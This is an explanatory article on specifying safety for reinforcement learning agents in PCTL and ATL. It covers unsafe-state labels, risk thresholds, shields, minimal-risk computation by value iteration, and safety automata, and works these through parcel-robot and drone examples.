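# Specifying safety for reinforcement learning in PCTL and ATL: unsafe-state properties and safety thresholds

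## What does a formal safety requirement add to a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent learns behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Researchers have applied the method to board games, driving, manufacturing and healthcare, and in some of these fields a wrong action can hurt someone. A formal safety requirement states, separately from the reward, what the agent must avoid and how reliably. Its author writes it in a logic where each formula has one fixed meaning. In plain words, a requirement might be "with probability at least 0.99, the robot never hits a person".

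### States, policies and runs

Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office building and must not hit people. The usual model for such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a starting state, the actions available in each state and, for every action in a state, a probability distribution over next states. A state might record the robot's position, its speed and where the nearest people are. If the robot drives forward at a blind corner, the next state might be one where it has passed the corner, with probability 0.98, or one where it has hit someone, with probability 0.02.

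A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action. It may choose at random, and it may depend on everything that has happened so far. Following a policy from the starting state produces a run, which is a sequence of states and actions. Each step involves chance, so one policy can produce many different runs, most of them harmless but a few harmful. Each step also yields a reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines the return of a run as the sum of γᵗrₜ over all steps t, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent tries to learn a policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the runs the policy can produce.

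To state a requirement, the modeller attaches labels to states, such as "at the depot", "delivered" or "unsafe". An unsafe state is one labelled "unsafe". For the parcel robot, these are the states in which it has hit a person. The label has no effect on the reward, and if the modeller forgets to label a collision state, no safety calculation will count that state as unsafe.

### Why a penalty does not fix the risk

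The obvious way to make the robot careful is to subtract a penalty c from its reward whenever it hits someone. Suppose the main hall has an expected reward of 10 and a 0.05 probability of hitting someone, while a back corridor has an expected reward of 8 and a 0.01 probability. The robot can also stay at the depot, with no reward and no risk. With the penalty included, the expected rewards are 10 − 0.05c for the hall, 8 − 0.01c for the corridor and 0 for the depot.

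| Penalty c | Best choice | Probability of hitting someone |
|---|---|---|
| below 50 | main hall | 0.05 |
| between 50 and 800 | back corridor | 0.01 |
| above 800 | stay at the depot | 0 |

A designer who sets c = 40 has accepted a risk of 0.05 without writing that number anywhere. The risk can also change while the penalty stays the same. If fast deliveries become more valuable and the hall now brings 14, the robot switches to the corridor at c = 150 instead of 50. With a penalty of 100, the robot used to take the corridor, but it now takes the hall at five times the risk.

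Some levels of risk cannot be achieved reliably by setting a penalty. Suppose the building's owner accepts a probability of 0.03. The best policy within that limit chooses between the hall and the corridor by tossing a fair coin, for an expected reward of 9. But the robot does best by always taking the hall if the penalty c is below 50, and the corridor if c is above 50. At 50, every mixture of the two routes has the same expected score, so the reward does not favour the fair coin toss.

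The same gap appears in a monitoring task from *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. Choosing at random between the two moves available at each point solves the task exactly, but no fixed weighting of rewards for the three places ensures that the agent learns this policy. If one region has a higher weight, the highest-scoring policy never visits the other. If the two regions have equal weights, a policy that ignores one of them scores at least as well as the required policy.

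Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a penalty cannot always replace a constraint in deep learning. For example, minimising cos x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, gives x = arcsin ε. The penalised sum cos x + c·sin x has its minimum at an endpoint of the interval for every c. Even when a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can take many training runs. In an experiment they replicate, searching for the coefficient that would leave a neural network with half its parameters took seven full training runs.

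Designers set the basic collision penalty in driving rewards by hand, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also reports that the vehicle safety standards ISO 26262 and SOTIF contain no definition of safety that a reward could use. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared how published rewards score a trip that crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. Of the nine rewards for which they could calculate this, seven gave the crash the higher score. They then computed, for each reward, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. For all nine, this rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States, though one of the rewards was written for a racing game.

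The same calculation can be done for the newer reward in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), which gives simulated drivers +1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision. If every trip ends either at the goal or in a single collision, driving scores better on average than staying parked as long as fewer than 57% of trips end in a crash. This break-even rate doesn't predict how the drivers will behave, because an agent that can avoid crashes without missing its goals still scores higher by doing so.

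*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) uses penalties to enforce a limit. It adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalises every run that goes over the limit. If the penalty is large enough, any optimal policy respects the constraint. The method works because someone has written the limit into the problem, which a collision penalty alone leaves out. Ramirez and colleagues emphasise this point. A stated level is either true or false of a trained model, so people can check it and contest it, and anyone who relaxes it does so visibly. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning.

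### Never and eventually

"Never hit a person" is a safety property, which states that something will not happen, and "deliver the parcel" is a liveness property, which states that something must happen. Lamport (1977) drew this distinction for computer programs in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, and Alpern and Schneider (1985) made it exact in *Defining Liveness*. A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and no continuation can repair the violation. A liveness property is never violated at such a point, because after any finite part of the run the required event could still happen. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "deliver the parcel and hit nobody on the way" combines "hit nobody before delivery" with "deliver eventually".

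The formal meaning of "safety" differs slightly from the everyday one. "The parcel arrives within 30 minutes" sounds like a promise that something good will happen, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as a safety property. Once 30 minutes have passed without a parcel, nothing later in the run can undo the failure.

The most important property here is avoidance, which requires that a run never reaches an unsafe state. Logicians write it as G ¬unsafe, where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". A robot that never leaves the depot satisfies it. The newsletter Computer Things makes the more general point that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. So the requirement does not replace the reward, which is still needed to get the robot to deliver anything.

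The property G ¬unsafe is true of a single run if the run never reaches an unsafe state. Probability is needed only to describe how likely a policy is to produce such a run. One collision therefore violates "never hit a person", but it does not by itself show that a policy violates "with probability at least 0.99, never hit a person".

### Checking a policy and constraining its training

The simplest use of a written requirement is to check a policy after training. Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains in the MDP, so an analyst can compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state and compare it with the limit. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) call a policy safe when the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the starting state is at most a given threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, "always take the corridor" passes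 and "always take the hall" fails, regardless of the reward for a delivery.

The requirement can also constrain what the agent learns, so that it looks for the highest expected return among the policies that stay within the limit the requirement sets. Many methods do this with a penalty that rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it is below the limit, so the designer chooses the limit instead of guessing c. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that such an agent meets its requirements on long-run average as long as the penalty keeps adjusting, under assumptions that include the existence of a policy that meets the requirements with some slack. If the adjustment stops, the current policy isn't guaranteed to be close to optimal. They therefore make the adjustable penalty weights part of the state and keep updating them after training. Such a constraint also doesn't prevent the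 agent from breaking the limit while it is still learning, which matters for a robot that learns among people.

### Shields

A shield is a component that enforces the safety requirement while the agent acts, both in training and afterwards, by blocking or replacing actions that would break it. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance from the requirement and a coarse model of how the environment responds. The computation has to look ahead. In their example, a car is heading for a cliff and braking at the edge is too late, so the shield must keep the car out of every state from which it can no longer stop in time. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the address on the parcel in the case of the parcel robot.

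A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A shield that acts before gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. At the blind corner, the list might contain "stop" and "creep forward" but not "full speed". A shield that acts after lets the agent choose any action and replaces forbidden choices with allowed ones. Könighofer and colleagues call these pre-shielding and post-shielding and compare their practical drawbacks. Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the agent, but it needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Several common algorithms have such versions. Post-shielding works with almost any algorithm, but it can disrupt learning because the agent may credit the reward to the action it chose when the shield carried out a different one. Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the action carried out.

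A small experiment tested what a shield adds to a penalty. A simulated drone must deliver a package past some buildings while wind may push it off course, with a probability of 5% in each cell of the grid. Crashing reduces the reward in every version. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, close to the walls. With shields that allowed a crash risk of 3% or 5% over 20 steps, it kept a little more distance. With a shield that allowed no risk, it flew all the way round the buildings and ended with a lower reward. The drones that were allowed a small risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one allowed no risk. The experiment used only one grid world and one penalty. A heavier penalty might also have moved the unshielded drone away from the walls, but its designers would have had to find that penalty by trial.

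A shield's guarantee holds only relative to its model. If a camera fails to recognise a person, a shield that relies on it will let the robot drive on. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not assume that the model's probabilities are already known. It learns those that matter for safety from data and gives a guarantee that holds with high confidence. Heck and colleagues point out that a shield that permits a small risk at each action may not keep the risk of the whole run below the limit.

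The wind in the drone experiment is random, but in a companion experiment Könighofer and colleagues treat a second drone as an opponent that actively tries to collide. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) handles chance by attaching a probability to a property such as G ¬unsafe, to specify how likely the agent must be to stay safe. When there are other players, a requirement in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) names those who work together to enforce the property whatever the rest do, which also identifies the players the agent must be safe against.

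## How does PCTL say that an unsafe state is almost never reached?

Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published PCTL in 1994. They wanted to express requirements such as "once a customer has asked for service, it follows within two seconds with probability at least 0.98". The older computation tree logic (CTL) could only require something of all runs or of at least one run. *Model Checking Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2018) describes PCTL as a variant of CTL that replaces "all" and "at least one" with bounds on probability.

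### The grammar

PCTL has two kinds of formula. A state formula, written Φ, is true or false in a state. A path formula, written φ, is true or false of a run. The grammar lists the permitted forms of each, with vertical bars between them:

Φ ::= true | a | ¬Φ | Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ | P∼p[φ]

φ ::= X Φ | Φ₁ U Φ₂ | Φ₁ U≤k Φ₂

Here a is a label such as "unsafe", ∧ means "and", ∼ stands for one of <, ≤, ≥ and >, p is a number from 0 to 1, and k is a number of steps. A label is true in the states that carry it. The formula P∼p[φ] is true in a state if the probability that a run starting there satisfies φ meets the bound ∼p. P∼p[φ] is itself a state formula, so one probability requirement can appear inside another.

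Two more operators, F and G, are abbreviations that the grammar does not need but that most safety requirements use.

| Path formula | A run satisfies it if | Example for the parcel robot |
|---|---|---|
| X Φ ("next") | Φ is true in the run's second state | X unsafe: the robot hits someone on its next step |
| Φ₁ U Φ₂ ("until") | Φ₂ is true in some state, and Φ₁ in every state before it | ¬unsafe U delivered: the robot delivers and hits nobody on the way |
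| Φ₁ U≤k Φ₂ ("bounded until") | the same happens within k steps | ¬unsafe U≤30 delivered: it does so in at most 30 steps |
| F Φ ("eventually") | Φ is true in some state | F unsafe: the robot hits someone sooner or later |
| G Φ ("always") | Φ is true in every state | G ¬unsafe: the robot never hits anyone |

F Φ is short for true U Φ, because "true" puts no condition on the earlier states. A run satisfies G ¬unsafe exactly when it does not satisfy F unsafe, but G can't be defined as "not F" because the grammar allows "not" only in front of state formulas. Baier and colleagues therefore define G through the probabilities.

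### Two ways to write the same bound

Every run either reaches an unsafe state or never does, so under any one policy the probabilities of F unsafe and G ¬unsafe add up to 1. If the robot hits someone with probability 0.004, it stays safe with probability 0.996. P≥0.99[G ¬unsafe] and P≤0.01[F unsafe] are therefore the same requirement. Converting one into the other means negating the property, replacing p with 1 − p and reversing the inequality. If the inequality is not reversed, P≥0.99[G ¬unsafe] becomes P≥0.01[F unsafe], which requires the robot to hit someone with probability at least 0.01.

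The strictest version is P≥1[G ¬unsafe]. Baier and colleagues show that it rules out every run that reaches an unsafe state, although "with probability 1" can in general allow exceptions. A run that reaches an unsafe state does so after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has a probability above zero, so a single such run would bring the probability of staying safe below 1. The liveness property P≥1[F delivered] can hold even if some runs never deliver. If the robot sets off only when a coin lands heads, and tosses again after each tails, it delivers with probability 1, although an endless series of tails remains possible.

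### Every policy or some policy

Hansson and Jonsson defined PCTL for Markov chains, which involve no choices because each state has a single distribution over next states. Every path formula therefore has a single probability to compare with the bound. In an MDP, the probability depends on the policy.

A small model, with a structure taken from Heck and colleagues, illustrates the difference. Suppose the parcel robot must pass two blind corners, s0 and s1, and then cross a crowded lobby, s2. At each corner it can be careful, which carries no risk, or risky, which leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1. Crossing the lobby leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1 whatever the robot does. The run ends when the robot crosses the lobby or hits someone.

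| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | careful | go to s1 |
| s0 | risky | unsafe with probability 0.1, otherwise s1 |
| s1 | careful | go to s2 |
| s1 | risky | unsafe with probability 0.1, otherwise s2 |
| s2 | cross | unsafe with probability 0.1, otherwise done |

A robot that is careful at both corners stays safe with probability 0.9. One risky choice lowers this to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and two lower it to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Policies that choose at random fall in between. For instance, a robot that tosses a fair coin at each corner stays safe with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.812.

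By the usual definition, P≥0.8[G ¬unsafe] is false in s0. Baier and colleagues define P∼p[φ] to be true on an MDP only if the bound holds under every policy. *The P operator*, a manual page for the widely used model checker PRISM, gives the same rule. (A model checker is a program that determines whether a formula is true of a model.) Three of the four policies without randomness meet the bound, but the formula is false because the policy that takes both risks avoids unsafe states with probability only 0.729.

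This convention suits the systems that engineers first checked this way. Kwiatkowska and Parker explain that the choices in an MDP can stand for unknown aspects of a system, such as the order in which its components run. An engineer who cannot control that order wants a guarantee that covers every possibility. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes the choices and its designers can influence them, so the designers usually want to know whether some policy meets the bound, and which one. Finding such a policy is called synthesis, while testing the bound against all policies is called checking or verification.

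For the robot, the answers depend on the required probability p as follows.

| Required probability p of staying safe | Does every policy meet it? | Does some policy meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.729 | yes | yes |
| above 0.729, up to 0.9 | no | yes |
| above 0.9 | no | no |

In the top row, the robot may learn any policy, because even the riskiest one stays within the limit. In the middle row, training or a shield must keep the robot within the limit. In the bottom row, no training method can meet the limit, so the designers must change the route or accept more risk. Heck and colleagues therefore assume that at least one policy meets the threshold.

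Under the "every policy" convention, a formula and its apparent opposite can both be false. In s0, P≥0.8[G ¬unsafe] is false because one policy stays safe with probability only 0.729, and P<0.8[G ¬unsafe] is false because another stays safe with probability 0.9. A "false" result for a safety formula on an MDP therefore doesn't show that the agent must be unsafe. Baier and colleagues point out that negation can also express "some policy" within PCTL. The formula ¬P<0.8[G ¬unsafe] means that not every policy falls below 0.8, so it is true exactly when at least one policy stays safe with probability 0.8 or more, as one does in s0.

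Whether P≥0.8[G ¬unsafe] holds can change during a run. Once the robot has passed the first corner unharmed, it stays safe with probability 0.81 even under its worst policy, so the formula is true in s1. It is also true in s2. A requirement on the whole task has to hold in the starting state, before the robot has faced any of the risks.

Once training has fixed the agent's policy, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, so it no longer matters whether the requirement is stated for "every policy" or "some policy". For a robot that learned to be careful at the first corner and risky at the second, the probability is 0.81 and the requirement holds.

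### Queries that return a number

A PCTL formula is either true or false, so its truth value doesn't show how far the probability is from the bound. For example, P≥0.8[G ¬unsafe] would be false in s0 whether the worst policy stayed safe with probability 0.799 or 0.01. Model checkers therefore also accept queries, which replace the bound with "=?". The query Pmax=?[G ¬unsafe] returns the highest probability of staying safe that any policy achieves, and Pmin=?[G ¬unsafe] returns the lowest. Strictly speaking, these are not PCTL formulas because they return numbers, but *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses the name "PCTL query" for them.

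| Query | Value in s0 | Policy that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Pmax=?[G ¬unsafe] | 0.9 | careful at both corners |
| Pmin=?[F unsafe] | 0.1 | careful at both corners |
| Pmin=?[G ¬unsafe] | 0.729 | risky at both corners |
| Pmax=?[F unsafe] | 0.271 | risky at both corners |

The policy most likely to stay safe is also the one least likely to reach an unsafe state, so Pmax=?[G ¬unsafe] = 1 − Pmin=?[F unsafe]. Computing 1 − Pmax=?[F unsafe] instead gives 0.729, the probability of staying safe under the worst policy.

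Every policy satisfies P≥p[G ¬unsafe] if Pmin=?[G ¬unsafe] is at least p, and some policy satisfies it if Pmax=?[G ¬unsafe] is at least p. These two values also help in judging a trained agent. *Weight-Space Programming* compares policies that language models wrote with the best value that any policy can reach. If the parcel robot ends its training with a 0.88 probability of staying safe, more training can raise that probability by at most 0.02, because the remaining 0.1 probability of becoming unsafe comes from the lobby.

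### Computing the minimal risk

The value of Pmin=?[F unsafe] in a state s is the minimal risk of that state, written r(s) here. It is 1 if s is unsafe. In any other state, the agent takes one action, chance determines the next state, and from there the agent can do no better than the minimal risk of that next state. The best action is the one for which the average of these values is lowest:

r(s) = minₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) · r(s′)

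T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The equation is recursive, since r appears on both sides.

In the corner example, we can solve for r by working backwards from the end. In the lobby, r(s2) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. At the second corner, being careful gives 0.1 and taking the risk gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so r(s1) is the smaller of the two, 0.1. The same calculation at the first corner gives r(s0) = 0.1.

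Working backwards fails when the agent can return to a state it has already visited. Suppose a robot at a corner can either wait and stay there, or drive on, with a 0.02 risk of hitting someone and no danger afterwards. The equation for its minimal risk r is then r = min(r, 0.02), which every number from 0 to 0.02 solves. The minimal risk is 0, because a robot that waits forever hits nobody. In general, the minimal risk is the smallest solution of the equations.

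One way to deal with such loops is to first find all the states with zero risk. The procedure starts with the set of all states that are not unsafe and repeatedly removes any state in which every action might lead out of the set, until no more can be removed. In each state that remains, the agent has an action that is certain to keep it inside the set, so the state's minimal risk is 0. This step depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. The same method finds the states from which a car can no longer brake before a cliff. Once the zero-risk states have the value 0, the equations for the other states have exactly one solution.

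Value iteration is the usual way to approximate that solution. Pranger (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a lecture at Graz University of Technology, goes through the method for the highest probability of reaching a set of states. For the minimal risk, one takes the lowest value over the actions instead of the highest. Start with 1 for the unsafe states and 0 for all others. In each round, put the current values into the right-hand side of the equation and use the results as the new values. For the two corners and the lobby this gives:

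| Round | Minimal risk: s0 | s1 | s2 | Maximal risk: s0 | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.271 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.271 | 0.19 | 0.1 |

The values after round n are the lowest and highest probabilities of reaching an unsafe state within n steps. In s0 the minimal risk stays at 0 for two rounds, because a robot that minimizes risk cannot reach an unsafe state before its third step. A requirement with a horizon of two steps would therefore not capture the risk in the lobby.

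In this example the values stop changing after three rounds, but in a model with loops they may only approach the answer. For example, each lap of a patrol might end in a collision with probability 0.01, end the patrol safely with probability 0.09, and otherwise lead to another lap. The true risk r of a collision is 0.1, since r = 0.01 + 0.9r, but value iteration produces 0.01, 0.019, 0.0271 and so on, getting closer to 0.1 without reaching it. Pranger stops iterating when no state's value changes by more than a small chosen amount. Small changes do not guarantee that the values are close to the true ones, so the result has some numerical error.

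The alternative is to solve the equations as a linear program, which means finding the best values of the unknowns subject to linear inequalities. With the unsafe states fixed at 1 and the zero-risk states at 0, the minimal risks are the largest numbers for which r(s) ≤ Σ T(s, a, s′) · r(s′) holds for every other state s and every action a. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares the two methods. The time to solve a linear program grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. Value iteration can take exponentially many rounds in the worst case, but on common benchmarks it is often faster than general-purpose linear-program solvers.

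This is the Bellman equation from reinforcement learning, which relates the value of a state to the values of its successors. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) notes that the highest probability of reaching a goal equals the optimal return when rewards are undiscounted and the agent gets 1 on entering the goal and 0 otherwise. In the same way, the minimal risk is the expected penalty of the best policy when entering an unsafe state carries a penalty of 1 and nothing else is penalised. The penalty must also be undiscounted. With γ = 0.9, a collision on the third step would count for only 0.81, and the risk of 0.1 in s0 would come out as 0.081. Discounting may even favour a policy that delays a collision over one that makes it less likely.

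### Reading off the safest policy

Once the minimal risks are known, the right-hand side of the equation can be computed separately for each action. The safest policy takes the action with the lowest value in each state. At both corners, the value is 0.1 for "careful" and 0.19 for "risky". The value for "risky" at the first corner is lower than the 0.271 for taking both risks because it is computed with the robot being careful at the second corner.

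Heck and colleagues call an action safe if it leaves the minimal risk unchanged. By this definition, "careful" is safe at both corners and "risky" is safe at neither. Crossing the lobby also counts as safe, despite its 0.1 risk, because the robot has no better option there.

Pranger notes that for properties without a step limit, the safest policy can fix one action for each state, so it needs neither memory nor randomness. Heck and colleagues add that a single policy minimizes the risk from every state. With a step limit, the best action can also depend on how many steps remain. The policy that earns the most reward within a risk limit can require randomness, as when the parcel robot tosses a fair coin to choose between the hall and the corridor.

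Baier and colleagues warn that when the aim is to maximise the probability of reaching a goal, an agent that always picks an action with the highest value may never reach it. Suppose the agent can either step to the goal or stay put. Both actions have the value 1, because after staying put it can still reach the goal with certainty, but an agent that always stays put never gets there. This problem does not arise when the aim is to minimise risk, since an agent that loops forever outside the unsafe states is safe. For the robot that can wait at its corner, the safest policy is to stay there forever. A designer can still use that policy as a benchmark or as a shield's fallback.

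Model checkers carry out all these steps automatically. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates them on First Orchard, a children's game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. A die determines every move unless it shows a basket, which lets the players pick any fruit. The full game has around 22,500 states. From such a model, the program Storm can compute the highest probability of winning and extract a strategy that achieves it.

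Many reinforcement learning tasks have very large state spaces. The state of an Atari video game, for example, fills 128 bytes of memory, which can hold more than 10³⁰⁸ different contents. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) write the safety requirement for such an agent in PCTL as P≥1−ε[G≤n Φ], which means that the condition Φ holds for the next n steps with probability at least 1 − ε. They apply the requirement only to the agent's current policy. Because they cannot solve the equations for this probability, they simulate runs in a learned model of the game and count how many stay safe. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they let the agent follow its policy as long as the requirement appears to hold, and switch to a more cautious backup policy when it does not.

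## Which states should be labelled unsafe, and for how long must they be avoided?

Anyone writing a requirement such as P≥0.99[G ¬unsafe] must decide which states to label "unsafe" and whether G covers the whole run or only a certain number of steps. A model checker computes a probability whether or not these choices are sensible.

### Label the harm or the point of no return?

A modeller could label only collisions as unsafe, or also the states that make a collision inevitable. If the parcel robot is driving towards a glass door, it may be too late to brake several steps before the collision. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) divides the states of a car near a curb into three sets: unsafe states, which people define; irrecoverable states, which are not unsafe themselves but lead to an unsafe state whatever the car does; and safe states, from which the car can always stay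 out of the other two sets.

The modeller usually doesn't need to label irrecoverable states by hand, because the unsafe states and the dynamics determine them uniquely, as *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes for models without chance. Suppose the robot's state records its speed, in cells per step, and its distance from the door. In each step the robot either keeps its speed or brakes, which lowers the speed by one, and then moves that many cells. It hits the door when the distance reaches 0. At speed 3, braking moves it two more cells and then one, so it can stop in time only if it is at least four cells away. At speed 1, one cell is enough. If the modeller labels only the collision as unsafe, calculating the minimal risk identifies the states from which the robot can't stop in time. A fixed margin of three cells around the door would also prevent the robot from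 approaching safely at speed 1.

Now suppose that each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.1, and that a failed attempt leaves the speed unchanged. The minimal risk at speed 3 is then as follows.

| Distance from the door | Reliable brakes | Brakes that fail with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cells | 1 | 1 |
| 4 cells | 0 | 0.271 |
| 5 cells | 0 | 0.198 |
| 6 cells | 0 | 0.118 |
| 7 cells | 0 | 0.037 |

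Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* that chance makes safety a matter of degree, whereas without it every state is either safe or lost. If a designer accepts a risk of 0.05, the calculation gives a braking distance of seven cells, so the designer doesn't have to draw a margin. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) let a simulated agent cross slippery ground next to lava. They label only the lava as unsafe, and the risk threshold determines how far from it their shield keeps the agent.

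These margins are reliable only if the model is accurate. If the model assumes reliable brakes but the real ones fail one time in ten, a robot that starts braking at four cells hits the door with probability 0.271 instead of 0. A designer who distrusts the model might make the robot start braking at seven cells instead, which would lower the true risk to 0.037. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar buffer, called safe padding, for an agent that learns its model while it acts. The padding blocks actions that would bring the agent too close to an area where the learned model predicts that something could go wrong.

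A safety margin set by hand should have its own label, such as "close". If the modeller also labels near misses "unsafe", Pmin=?[F unsafe] becomes the minimum probability of a collision or a near miss, which can't be compared with a limit on collisions alone.

### Requirements about the past

Some requirements concern the history of a run. Suppose the robot may enter a laboratory once, to deliver a parcel, but not a second time. Labels on the robot's positions can't express this rule, because whether being in the laboratory is a violation depends on whether the robot has been there before.

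The solution is to add memory to the state. A safety automaton is a machine with finitely many memory states that reads the labels of a run one step at a time. The automaton for the laboratory rule needs four memory states.

| Memory | Meaning | If the robot is now in the lab | If it is now elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | has never been in the lab | go to q1 | stay in q0 |
| q1 | is on its first visit | stay in q1 | go to q2 |
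| q2 | has left after its first visit | go to q3 | stay in q2 |
| q3 | has entered a second time | stay in q3 | stay in q3 |

The automaton starts in q0. If the robot's positions are corridor, lab, lab, corridor, lab, the memory goes through q0, q1, q1, q2 and q3. The second step in the lab does not count as a second entry because the robot has not left the lab since entering. The fifth position completes a bad prefix, which is the beginning of a run that violates the safety property however the run continues. The automaton therefore never leaves q3. Waga and colleagues include this in their definition of a safety automaton, which allows no transition from a violation back to a safe memory state.

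To use the automaton, the modeller replaces each state s of the MDP with pairs (s, q), where q is the current memory. The actions, rewards and probabilities stay the same. The modeller labels every pair containing q3 "unsafe", and the requirement is again G ¬unsafe. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proves that, under any policy on these pairs, the probability of respecting the original rule is 1 minus the probability of reaching an unsafe pair.

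The memory can greatly change the minimal risk. Suppose the floor outside the laboratory is slippery, and each time the robot has to pass the door, it slides in with probability 0.05. With one pass left, the minimal risk is 0 if the memory is q0 and 0.05 if it is q2. With two passes left and the memory at q0, the robot would have to slide in both times, so the risk is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. A policy that depends only on the robot's position can't distinguish these situations, so the agent has to learn on pairs of position and memory.

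A counter is a safety automaton whose memory is a number. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) uses one in a streaming task. In each of 40 steps, an agent fills a buffer of up to 20 packets by fast or slow transmission, and it may choose "fast" at most 20 times. The state records the buffer level and the number c of fast transmissions so far, and it is unsafe if c > 20. The counter therefore turns a requirement on actions into one on states. It can stop at 21 because the agent has already broken the rule by then. With 21 buffer levels and 22 values of c, the model has 462 states, as the paper reports.

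Counters can also measure time. In a water-tank example from Waga and colleagues, at least three steps must pass between two changes of a valve, to protect the hardware, so the memory records how long ago the valve last moved. For the Atari game Seaquest, Goodall and Belardinelli require a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. This takes 31 memory states, so the set of pairs can be up to 31 times as large as the original model. They avoid building the pairs for this game because their agent learns a neural network model that already summarises the history, which they train to predict violations.

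Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs with operators such as G and U. This method reduces every LTL safety property to avoiding unsafe states, so an algorithm that can only handle G ¬unsafe can be used for all of them, though it needs a larger model.

### What the model can leave out

We can leave other facts out of the state, including any that affect only the reward. In Pac-Man, the player collects dots in a maze and must not let the ghosts catch it. Each dot is either still there or gone, so n dots multiply the number of states by 2ⁿ. For one maze, Jansen and colleagues count about 10⁵⁰ states with the dots and about 10¹² without them. Leaving them out doesn't change the risk, because in this model neither the player's moves nor the ghosts' behaviour depends on the dots.

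At run time, what the agent observes has to be matched to a state of the smaller model. In the software that Pranger and Könighofer describe, the user writes a function that does this by keeping the features that matter for safety and discarding the rest.

A modeller can test whether a fact is safe to drop by comparing two states that differ only in that fact. Both should have the same safety labels, and every action should lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, ignoring that fact. A parcel's address passes this test, but the parcel's weight fails if a heavy load lengthens the braking distance. The dots would also fail if the ghosts guarded the remaining dots, since the dots would then help to predict where the ghosts go.

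### From one step to a whole run

The last choice is the horizon. If each step carries the same risk p, the probability of staying safe for n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the risk of the run is

R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Solving for p gives the risk per step that a limit R on the run allows:

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)

For small risks this is close to R/n. The table applies both formulas.

| Steps | Probability of staying safe if p = 0.001 | Risk per step that gives R = 0.01 |
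|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.00001 |
| no limit | 0 | 0 |

An agent with a constant risk of 0.001 per step satisfies P≥0.99[G≤10 ¬unsafe] but violates P≥0.01[G ¬unsafe]. A threshold has no clear meaning without its horizon. Converting steps into time also helps. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 288,000 steps in an eight-hour shift, so a risk limit of 0.01 per shift allows only about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per step.

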